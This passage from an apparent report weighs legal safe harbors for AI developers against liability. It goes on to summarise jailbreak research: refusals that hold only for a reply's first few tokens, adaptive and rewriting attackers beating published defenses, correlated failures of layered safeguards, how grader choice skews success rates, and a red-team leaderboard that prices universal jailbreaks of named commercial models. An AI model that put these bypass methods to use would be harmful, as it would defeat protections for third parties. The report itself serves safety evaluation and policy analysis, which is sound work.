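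Work on one task may also help with the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measured task is more attractive when work on it makes the other task easier. For example, a developer that collects dangerous requests to train refusals could reuse them to train a classifier. But under the shield in the example, even a $500,000 classifier would bring the developer no legal benefit.

### Minimum standards with and without immunity

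The standard economic comparison of liability with regulation comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three into a formal model. Each firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

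x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the chance that the victim sues, h the harm and y the firm's assets. A firm that might escape a lawsuit, or that could not pay damages in full, spends too little on care. A regulator can impose a minimum standard, but it does not know how much harm each firm might do, so a single standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Shavell finds that liability and regulation work best together unless liability is very weak.

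In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms also face liability, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. Without that standard, only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm would spend less than $70. The others spend more because they might have to pay damages.

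The minimum can be as low as $70 because firms that meet it can still be held liable, which Shavell notes is the general legal principle. If a legislature shielded firms that met the minimum from liability, every firm would stop at $70, including those that could cause $100,000 of harm.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became a 1990 article, also recommend combining the two, but for a different reason. Under negligence, a firm has to guess how much care a court will later require. It minimizes

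C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where C is the cost of precaution, A the expected accident cost and R the probability that a court finds the precaution inadequate. More precaution makes accidents less costly and also improves the firm's chances in court. A firm that knows roughly where the line is will take too much care, to be safely over it. If it has little idea, a bit more precaution barely changes its odds, and it takes too little.

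Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty. AI developers are probably in a similar position, since courts have not settled how much care they owe. A minimum standard helps in this case because it makes firms more careful, and the best minimum is below the ideal level of care. A minimum makes firms that are already too cautious even more cautious. This model, too, assumes that a firm can meet the standard and still lose in court. The two models therefore support requiring basic safeguards such as refusals, as long as developers remain liable when those safeguards are not enough.

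### When a presence shield makes developers safer

The invented example began with a developer that pays for all the harm it causes, but few AI developers can expect to do so under current law. If victims recover only 40 percent of the time, having no safeguards costs the developer $4 million, refusals alone cost $4.2 million, and both safeguards cost $4.8 million, so the developer builds no safeguards. A presence shield would then improve safety, because the developer could spend $1 million on refusals to avoid $4 million of expected damages.

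More generally, let E be what the developer expects to pay if the harm occurs, in millions of dollars. Its three totals are

0.10E for no safeguards, 1 + 0.08E for refusals, 4 + 0.02E for both

All three lines equal 5 when E is 50. Above that, the developer would build both without a shield, so a presence shield lowers safety. Between 10 and 50, it would build nothing without a shield, so the shield raises safety by getting it to add refusals. Below 10, the developer wouldn't spend $1 million even to get the shield. The lines meet at a single point only because of the numbers in this example, but there will usually be some range in which the shield raises safety. Whether a shield encourages weak safeguards depends heavily on how strong liability would have been without it.

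### What would restore the robust choice

The shields in Illinois SB 3444 and the RISE Act exclude recklessness, which could give the developer a reason to build more. Let r be the probability that a court, after the harm, finds it reckless to have relied on refusals alone. Assume that courts never find a developer with robust layers reckless. Refusals now cost 1 + 8r and both still cost 4, so the developer builds both if

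1 + 8r > 4, or r > 3/8 = 37.5 percent

This is a high probability for a claim as hard to prove as recklessness. Ordinary negligence gives the same formula with a higher r, because a court that understood the figures would see that $3 million of robust layers would have prevented $6 million of expected harm. The threshold falls as the harm grows. With $1 billion of harm and the same costs and probabilities, r only has to exceed 3.75 percent, so a recklessness exception could have had much more effect on the disasters that SB 3444 covered, if the developer could pay.

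Juries might also find recklessness more readily if they know that the victims will otherwise get nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests whether mock jurors adjust fault in AI cases to prevent that outcome. It cites a related finding by Best and Donohue that juries were less likely to put the victim's share of fault above 50 percent in states where doing so would deny the victim any money than in states where it would only reduce the award.

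Losses outside court could also persuade the developer to build the robust layers. If the harm would cost it L million dollars in lost customers, which the shield does not cover, it builds both if

4 + 0.02L < 1 + 0.08L, or L > 50

The developer would have to lose more than half as much as the victims. That is plausible when a chatbot harms its own paying users, but less so when it harms a stranger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

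Business customers can pass some of this pressure on to the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Bad advice embarrasses the agencies, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the developer gains from safety even if nobody blames it. But the developer may still invest too little in safety, because the fees do not fully reflect the value of a safer model. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, which customer reviews are least likely to reveal.

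Together, lost business and the risk of a recklessness finding make the robust safeguard the developer's better choice again if 8r + 0.06L > 3, where r is the probability of that finding and L is the business the developer expects to lose, in millions of dollars. If the developer expects to lose $20 million, r has to exceed only 22.5 percent.

A legislature could instead replace the presence condition with a test. Robust products always pass and keep the shield, while products with refusals alone pass with probability q. The developer builds both if

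1 + 8(1 − q) > 4, or q < 5/8 = 62.5 percent

So the test fails if weak products pass it more than 62.5 percent of the time. As with the recklessness threshold, the developer will pay for the robust layers only if skipping them brings more than a 37.5 percent chance of losing the shield. A fairly crude test could therefore work. If robust products passed only 90 percent of the time, the limit for weak ones would fall slightly, to 60 percent. But developers may learn to pass the test without making their products much safer, which would raise q.

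| Legal rule and circumstances | No safeguards ($ million) | Refusals only ($ million) | Refusals and robust layers ($ million) | Developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 10 | 9 | 6 | Both |
| Victims recover 40% of the time | 4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | Nothing |
| Presence shield | 10 | 1 | 4 | Refusals |
| Presence shield; refusals alone found reckless 20% of the time | 10 | 2.6 | 4 | Refusals |
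| Presence shield; refusals alone found reckless 50% of the time | 10 | 5 | 4 | Both |
| Presence shield; $20 million of lost business | 12 | 2.6 | 4.4 | Refusals |
| Presence shield; $60 million of lost business | 16 | 5.8 | 5.2 | Both |
| Performance test that weak products pass 80% of the time | 10 | 2.6 | 4 | Refusals |
| Performance test that weak products pass 50% of the time | 10 | 5 | 4 | Both |

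### The case for presence conditions

In the example so far, the developer releases its model whatever the law requires. If liability instead keeps a useful model off the market, the public loses its benefits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make the strongest economic argument for safe harbors on this basis. They assume that courts make mistakes, that firms capture only part of the value they create, and that the government cannot subsidize them. Under these assumptions, some careful firms stay out of the market for fear of losing a lawsuit they should win.

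Suppose the developer would earn $3 million from its model and the public would gain another $20 million. Under full liability, the developer's lowest total cost is $6 million, so it does not release the model. Under a shield that requires robust layers, its cost would still be $4 million, more than it would earn. Under a presence shield, it spends $1 million on refusals and releases the model, and society gains $14 million after subtracting that spending and $8 million of expected harm. If the developer would instead earn $5 million, it would also release the model under the shield that requires robust layers, and society would gain $19 million, compared with $16 million under the presence shield.

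Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that a complete safe harbor is best only when society gains even from the activity of negligent firms. They think this might be true of some drugs with very high social benefits but not of cars or airplanes. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages without eliminating them. A 40 percent discount for developers with refusals would lower the example developer's total from $6 million to $5.2 million, and the developer would still build both. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's safe harbor also depends on a regulator that examines each firm and decides whether it needs extra precautions. None of the AI shields provides for this.

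Kolstad and colleagues' model suggests that certainty is valuable in itself. A developer can know before release whether it has published a protocol, but not how a jury will judge an attack success rate three years later. Publication is also cheaper to prove. A judge can check a published document in an hour, while a dispute over attack results involves experts, access to the model and an argument about how many tries are fair.

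The savings may be modest, though, because courts examine a developer's care only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation. If a trial over the safeguards in the example cost $5 million, its expected cost would be $400,000 for a developer with refusals alone and $100,000 for one with both. Both amounts are much smaller than the $3 million that society loses under the presence shield. The comparison would change for lawsuits over smaller, more frequent injuries, because experts could cost more than the damages.

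Small firms have a good argument for simple conditions, since a serious red-team test may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company. They may also struggle to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that insurers are excluding more AI risks as losses mount. But this argument gives little support to SB 3444, which covered only developers of frontier models. A legislature could also give easier conditions to small firms only, much as Illinois exempted them from the main duties in SB 315.

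The most serious argument is that developers that test their safeguards can face more liability than those that don't. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks, which is especially troubling because society depends on those companies to discover them. In the example, suppose that a court would find the developer reckless 60 percent of the time if it tested its refusals, saw them fail and released the model anyway, but only 10 percent of the time if it never tested. Under a presence shield with a recklessness exception, testing and doing nothing costs $5.8 million, testing and adding the robust layers costs $4 million, and not testing costs $1.8 million, so the developer chooses not to test.

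A presence condition can solve this problem if it requires a test. A developer that must test to get the shield can no longer avoid learning how easily its safeguards can be bypassed, and the robust layers become its cheapest option. SB 3444 had roughly this structure, since it required developers to publish testing procedures and made an exception to the shield for recklessness. The shield might have worked better than critics expected if developers had promised tests hard enough to produce bad results and courts had treated those results as evidence of recklessness.

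Other proposals would protect testing more directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Without the duty to correct, a developer could earn protection just by documenting its failures. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers pay extra damages if they injure someone after failing to investigate the risk or to hire independent evaluators, though he doubts that any change to liability can fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant.

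*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability for customers' misuse. Certifiers would have to verify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Several certifiers would compete, with measures to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers. Whether the shield rewards robust safeguards would depend on what certifiers measure and how readily they refuse a certificate.

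### Where the model breaks down

Full liability works in the example because the developer can pay. If its assets are below $50 million, it builds nothing, for the same reason as a developer that loses only 40 percent of its cases. Frontier developers are far richer, but their models could also do far more harm. A company's liability is in effect capped at what it can pay, and the victims absorb the rest, as an article in Lawfare explains. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) summarizes a proposal to cover the shortfall through shared residual liability, modeled on the associations that cover claims against failed insurance companies.

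Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when damages would bankrupt a developer, because the developer can avoid liability by taking care. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets that faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and cut the risk to 1 percent, advanced ones cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1 percent.

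Under strict liability, the basic measures are cheapest for the company, at $60 million including expected losses, compared with $75 million for the advanced ones. Under negligence, the advanced measures are cheapest, at $50 million, if a court would accept them as reasonable care. On Ramakrishnan's figures, the company would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive measures under any liability rule, because its expected loss with no safety measures at all is only 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million. Negligence therefore gives it too little incentive to adopt them, though Ramakrishnan calls that incentive significant. A shield would make little difference to whether the company adopts the comprehensive measures, since only direct regulation or some other motive could lead it to do so.

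Even without a shield, court errors can lead a developer to rely on refusals that are easy to bypass. Suppose that under ordinary negligence a court finds refusals alone inadequate 40 percent of the time and mistakenly blames a developer with robust layers 20 percent of the time. Refusals alone then cost the developer $4.2 million, while refusals plus robust layers cost $4.4 million, so the developer builds only refusals. A shield with a reasonably accurate performance test would improve on these courts.

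The example also has only one company, while many AI products combine a general model with another firm's software. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer that invests first and a specialist that adapts its model. In this setup, a weak minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect in a model with competition and bargaining over fees, and attributes the earlier result to a simpler setup. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raise safety investment, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the developer out of the market.

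Full liability may not be the right benchmark either. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth to them. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for flaws in the bank's software. Greater liability makes the bank repair flaws faster, but the attacker anticipates this and hurries, so partial liability can be best. The example's fixed probabilities leave out this kind of response. People who learn that a developer has added a new classifier may work harder to get around it, and the 2 percent risk would then be too low.

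Finally, the model assumes that the evidence reaching a court is fixed, although developers create most of it. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI systems that act as doctors and finds that the best rule, which may be a safe harbor, depends on how well the medical record separates the AI's errors from other causes of harm. Chan also considers developers that design the record with future lawsuits in mind. A chatbot company could do the same by logging every refusal in detail while keeping few records of conversations in which a user reworded the request and got an answer.

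## Laboratory tests of refusals and layered safeguards

The invented example assumed that refusals prevent little harm because most people who intend harm reword their requests. Laboratory tests can show whether real refusals are this weak.

The simplest test compares how models handle dangerous requests in plain words and in disguise. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports such a test of seven small open-weight models, with 50 prompts of each kind. The models gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 7.7 percent of the plain requests and to 62.3 percent of those in the most effective disguise. Gemma2-9B, Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B had perfect records on plain requests, yet each failed on 56 to 62 percent of the prompts in that disguise. With another disguise, Gemma failed twice as often as Llama. Mistral-7B answered 46 percent of the plain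 requests and did worse than the others under both disguises. Poor results on plain requests were therefore a reliable sign of poor results under attack, but perfect results were little help in predicting how a model would do. Most failures were mild, and the automated grader rated only 7.1 percent of the answers to the most effective disguise as fully harmful.

A perfect record can also be partly luck, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. None succeeded on a single try. When the researchers repeated each request 100 times word for word, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, according to the strictest of three graders. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42 percent.

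*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures this hidden risk by estimating how likely a model is to produce harmful replies other than its most likely one. Among open models with an attack success rate of zero on a standard test, the estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred, and they correlated with how often real attacks succeeded.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a particular harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest once that token is there:

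P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

Training can make a full harmful reply very unlikely by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. Suppose it cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 50 percent to 0.1 percent but leaves the chance of completing the answer after that opening at 90 percent. The chance of a full harmful reply falls from 45 percent to 0.09 percent, which is an excellent test result. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still completes the harmful answer nine times in ten.

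Qi and colleagues showed how much a reply's opening words affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. Versions of Llama 2 and Gemma without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 and 85 percent of 330 harmful requests, respectively. When the researchers made every reply start with a short refusal phrase, the most effective phrase cut those rates to 2 and 1 percent. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96 percent of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize," but when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42 percent of the time.

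This can happen without anyone deliberately cutting corners. People who write example replies for training put the refusal at the start, and they have no natural reason to write a reply that begins to help and then stops. Later training scores replies that the model generates itself. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalize.

Deeper refusals took little additional training, at least in this experiment. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The success rate of the attack described above fell from 42 to 3 percent, while that of a different, automated attack fell only from 37 to 18 percent. The model's win rate against an older model on general helpfulness slipped from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Llama 2 had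 already given no harmful answers to the plain requests, so a test of plain requests could not have detected the improvement. A developer would get no credit for it under a presence condition that any refusal satisfies.

Standard training still had this weakness in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common method with a newer one that presents the training material in stages. The newer method suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as the common one between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

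### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many published tests of safeguards use a fixed list of known attacks. A developer can train a model against these attacks or similar ones and score well without stopping new kinds of attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Two defenses that rely on careful wording of the model's instructions let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist attacks, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three of the four separate filters let through more than 90 percent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent.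 The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every defense on a selection of the test scenarios. An automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases on the same selection.

Nasr and colleagues gave these attackers advantages that ordinary users lack: large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence scores. They wanted to learn whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. Many of the defenses dealt with prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, rather than with refusals. The researchers think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The experiment is still strong evidence that a low score on a fixed list of attacks means little. If a legal test were built from old attacks, weak products could easily pass it more often than the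 62.5 percent limit in the invented example.

### Seven safeguards and the same hundred requests

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for judging refusals, because it tests a refusal measure and six other safeguards against the same attacks. The refusal measure is a hidden instruction that encourages the model to refuse. The strongest of the others is a guard classifier that checks both the request and the answer. Two probes check the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. Two filters look for improbable text and odd strings of characters. The last safeguard sends the model several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority of its responses.

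Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on 100 harmful requests, mainly with Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model whose own refusals are weak. They chose a weak model so that some attacks would succeed and the safeguards could be compared. They used plain requests, requests with a fixed attack text added, and two adaptive attackers. The search attacker automatically combines and revises prompts, and tried a median of 720 per request. The rewriting attacker is a language model that reads the replies and rewords its request, and it tried only 24. Each adaptive attacker ran three times against each safeguard. The table gives the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded and of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

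| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Plain requests | Fixed attack | Search attacker | Rewriting attacker | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 32 | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Instruction to refuse | 3 | 13 | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Guard classifier | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 26 |
| Probe, middle of the model | 3 | 29 | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Probe, early in the model | 3 | 32 | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Improbable-text filter | 7 | 0 | 72 | 24 | 8 |
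| Odd-string filter | 7 | 32 | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Vote over altered copies | 3 | 5 | 65 | 19 | 20 |

Plain requests rarely succeeded even without a safeguard. Their success rate was 7 percent with no safeguard and 3 percent with the refusal instruction, a difference small enough to be chance. The instruction made no difference against the search attacker, which succeeded on 75 percent of the harmful requests with it and 74 percent without. The extra point does not mean that the instruction helped the attacker, because each search against a safeguard started from prompts already found against the unprotected model and so had more time to succeed.

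With the instruction, the model left 39 percent of the harmless requests unanswered, up from 8 percent. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the share rose from 16 to 86 percent. This is close to pure refusal theater, because users would have noticed the change and the model would have looked extremely cautious, but the search attacker got through as often as before.

The instruction did better in other tests from the same study. It cut the rewriting attacker's success rate from 22 to 7 percent, the best result of any safeguard against that attacker. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna, it cut the search attacker's success rate from about 15 to 5 percent. Refusals may therefore stop someone who gives up after a couple of dozen tries, especially if the underlying model is already fairly resistant.

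The guard classifier had the opposite record. It cut the search attacker's success rate from 74 to 3 percent, but the rewriting attacker, which needed a thirtieth as many prompts, still succeeded 19 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the search attacker's prompts still looked like jailbreak attempts, whereas the rewritten requests looked innocent. The invented example counted classifiers among the robust layers, but this one was robust against only one of the two attackers. A court that saw only the 3 percent figure would be misled about the classifier, much as it would be about the refusal instruction if it saw only that safeguard's 3 percent on plain requests.

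The probe in the middle of the model failed more completely. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the search attacker had prepared against it. On plain requests, it scored a randomly chosen harmful request as more dangerous than a randomly chosen harmless one 93 percent of the time. The early probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was partly detecting topics.

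A high number of blocked attacks can be weak evidence that a safeguard works. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost all of these would have failed without it, so the results were nearly the same as with no safeguard. The refusal count that OpenAI cited in the Tumbler Ridge case has the same weakness.

Vicuna and the Llama 2 version in this study are small, old models with seven billion parameters each, and the attacks took place within a single exchange. The percentages therefore should not be applied to current commercial systems, which other testers have attacked directly. The tests also cannot show how developers respond to incentives, because the researchers chose the safeguards and faced no threat of lawsuits. A developer that wanted to look cautious at the lowest cost would find the refusal instruction attractive, since it requires no training and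 no extra model, but the tests do not show whether any developer would choose it for that reason.

### What a second layer adds

Developers increasingly combine safeguards. In *Second Key Update*, an interim edition of the international safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument that if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm. They also acknowledge important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

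The benefit of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same prompts as the first. Suppose that one layer lets through a share p₁ of attacks and another a share p₂. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 10 percent and the failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 5.5 percent. If the layers always fail together, ρ is 1 and the second layer adds nothing, leaving the figure at 10 percent.

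The odd-string filter let through 74 percent of the search attacker's requests, and the vote over altered copies let through 65 percent. If the two safeguards failed independently, 48 percent of requests would get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a correlation of 0.525 between the two safeguards' failures, which raises the prediction to 59 percent. When the search attacker targeted both safeguards together, 66 percent of the requests succeeded, so the pair did no better than the vote alone.

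Chance probably explains part of the gap between 59 and 66 percent. The prediction counts a request only if it succeeded in two separate searches, and a search can miss a request by chance. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of only 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that, so the results show no sign that particular safeguards shared a special weakness. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, regardless of what protected the model.

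Adding layers helped somewhat. Without the guard classifier, the other six safeguards together let through 57 percent, compared with 65 percent for the best of them alone and 47 percent predicted from the separate tests. The guard classifier alone let through 3 percent, and all seven safeguards together let through about 2 percent. A developer that listed all seven in its safety protocol would get nearly all of its protection against this attacker from the guard classifier.

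The full stack also refused many more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one caused a refusal for 60 of the 100 harmless requests. Together they caused 83 refusals, including 23 that no safeguard had caused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between layers, since the refusal instruction and the vote both change what the model reads. On the larger set of harmless requests, the stack refused 398 of 400. On Llama 2, the stack had a perfect score on attack success, letting through none of 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets.

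### Successful attacks with useless answers

Tests can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. Some early studies counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse, even if the answer was nonsense. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

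They then had five people rate 1,361 responses to attacks on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. A program that only looked for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader, which also judged whether an answer was specific and convincing, was only 0.01 too high. They found that the attacks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make the models' answers worse. This was only partly reassuring, because an attacker who could pick the best of 37 methods for each request got nearly perfect scores on all three models tested.

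The measured success rate still depends heavily on the grader. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks on three models and got a success rate of 96.0 percent from a program that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7 percent from a grader that used Souly and colleagues' criteria. They read a sample of 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only reworded the request. A company that wanted its safeguards to look strong could choose the stricter grader and truthfully report 2.7 percent.

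Strict graders can miss real harm, too. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author read 618 responses, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the automated labels. That author judged 494 harmful, while the automated graders judged 402 harmful. The main grader also declined to score some responses, and counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates against most safeguards by 7 to 9 percentage points. Errors of this size make it hard to rank the weaker safeguards, but they are too small to explain the difference between 3 and 74 percent.

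An easily bypassed refusal would still give some protection if bypassing it always ruined the model's answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this effect using models trained to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where anyone can check the answers. Attacks that got past these refusals made the answers worse.

Jailbreaks reduce performance much less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on Anthropic's models, using science questions as a substitute for harmful ones. The attacks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by an average of 33.1 percent, but they lowered the more capable Opus 4.6's score by only 7.7 percent when it had the most time to think, and the strongest attack lowered it by about 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to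 rely on attacks making a model's answers worse. The loss may still be large on long tasks that a model carries out step by step. In a preliminary experiment on such tasks, some of the attacks lowered performance by an average of 40 percent in a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

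## Red-team tests of commercial models

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same attacks on four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It is the most direct check so far on whether a company's visible refusals match its real protection. All four models refuse dangerous requests. Customers can reach them only through the companies' own services, so each company could also add filters and monitoring.

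### How FAR.AI ran the test

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They applied the attacks to 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

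Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million conversations. The researchers therefore first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from a domain unless it succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and those that succeeded on at least half were then tried on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75 percent of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

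An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed that it was helpful, relevant and detailed enough. FAR.AI staff checked the graders by reading 600 answers. The graders had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low. The 600 included 200 randomly chosen answers from older Anthropic and OpenAI models, and after a second reading the staff found no successful attacks among those 200. Missed attacks are therefore unlikely to explain why those two companies did so well.

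| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

In a test reported in an appendix, the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without disguise and counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies gave real help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request. Under attack, Gemini had 249 universal jailbreaks and Sol had none, a difference that no one could have seen from their refusals of plain requests.

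Grok's 15 answers were a mild warning sign, since it withheld help on 96 percent of the plain requests. All four products would have met a legal requirement to refuse 95 percent of such requests. Gemini and Grok showed no warning sign in chemistry, where neither answered any of the 72 plain requests, even with ten tries at each, yet both had universal jailbreaks in that domain.

### What a jailbreak costs

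The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, this implies total spending of about $3,700. The figures cover what the companies charge for using their models but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone without those tools would find the search harder.

In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the average price of a jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain alone at $24. A jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average. FAR.AI overstates this result when it claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, because it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

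A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modeled an attacker who takes candidates from the pool in random order, screens each one on eight requests, and tries the survivors on a total of 103. The attacker stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

price per try × tries per candidate × candidates needed × adjustment for near-duplicates

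If a share s of candidates passes the screen, the average number of tries per candidate is 8 + 95s. With s at 10 percent, that is 17.5 tries, compared with 103 to test every candidate fully. The last factor raises the number of tries needed when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because an attacker who doesn't think of that idea won't find any of them.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the screen pays roughly five to eleven times as much. The dollar figures are therefore rough, but Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

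For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, there were no successes to divide by, so FAR.AI estimated a lower bound. Suppose that a share f of the attacks in the pool are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is

(1 − f)^1000

If 0.3 percent of the attacks in the pool were universal, there would be a 5 percent chance that 1,000 attacks drawn from it would all fail. So after 1,000 failures, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are universal, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues use similar reasoning to estimate a cost of at least $14,200.

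This bound applies only to someone who searches the same pool in the same way. A lucky attacker might find a jailbreak early, and one with a better method might spend much less. If the pool contains no universal jailbreak, even an exhaustive search of it will fail. The bound is also the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show which is stronger.

### Protection in one domain and not another

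Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each company's service blocked plain requests before the model began to answer. Fable 5's service blocked all of them. The table gives the rates for the other three services, averaged over the two kinds of request, and the modeled costs for the two models that FAR.AI broke.

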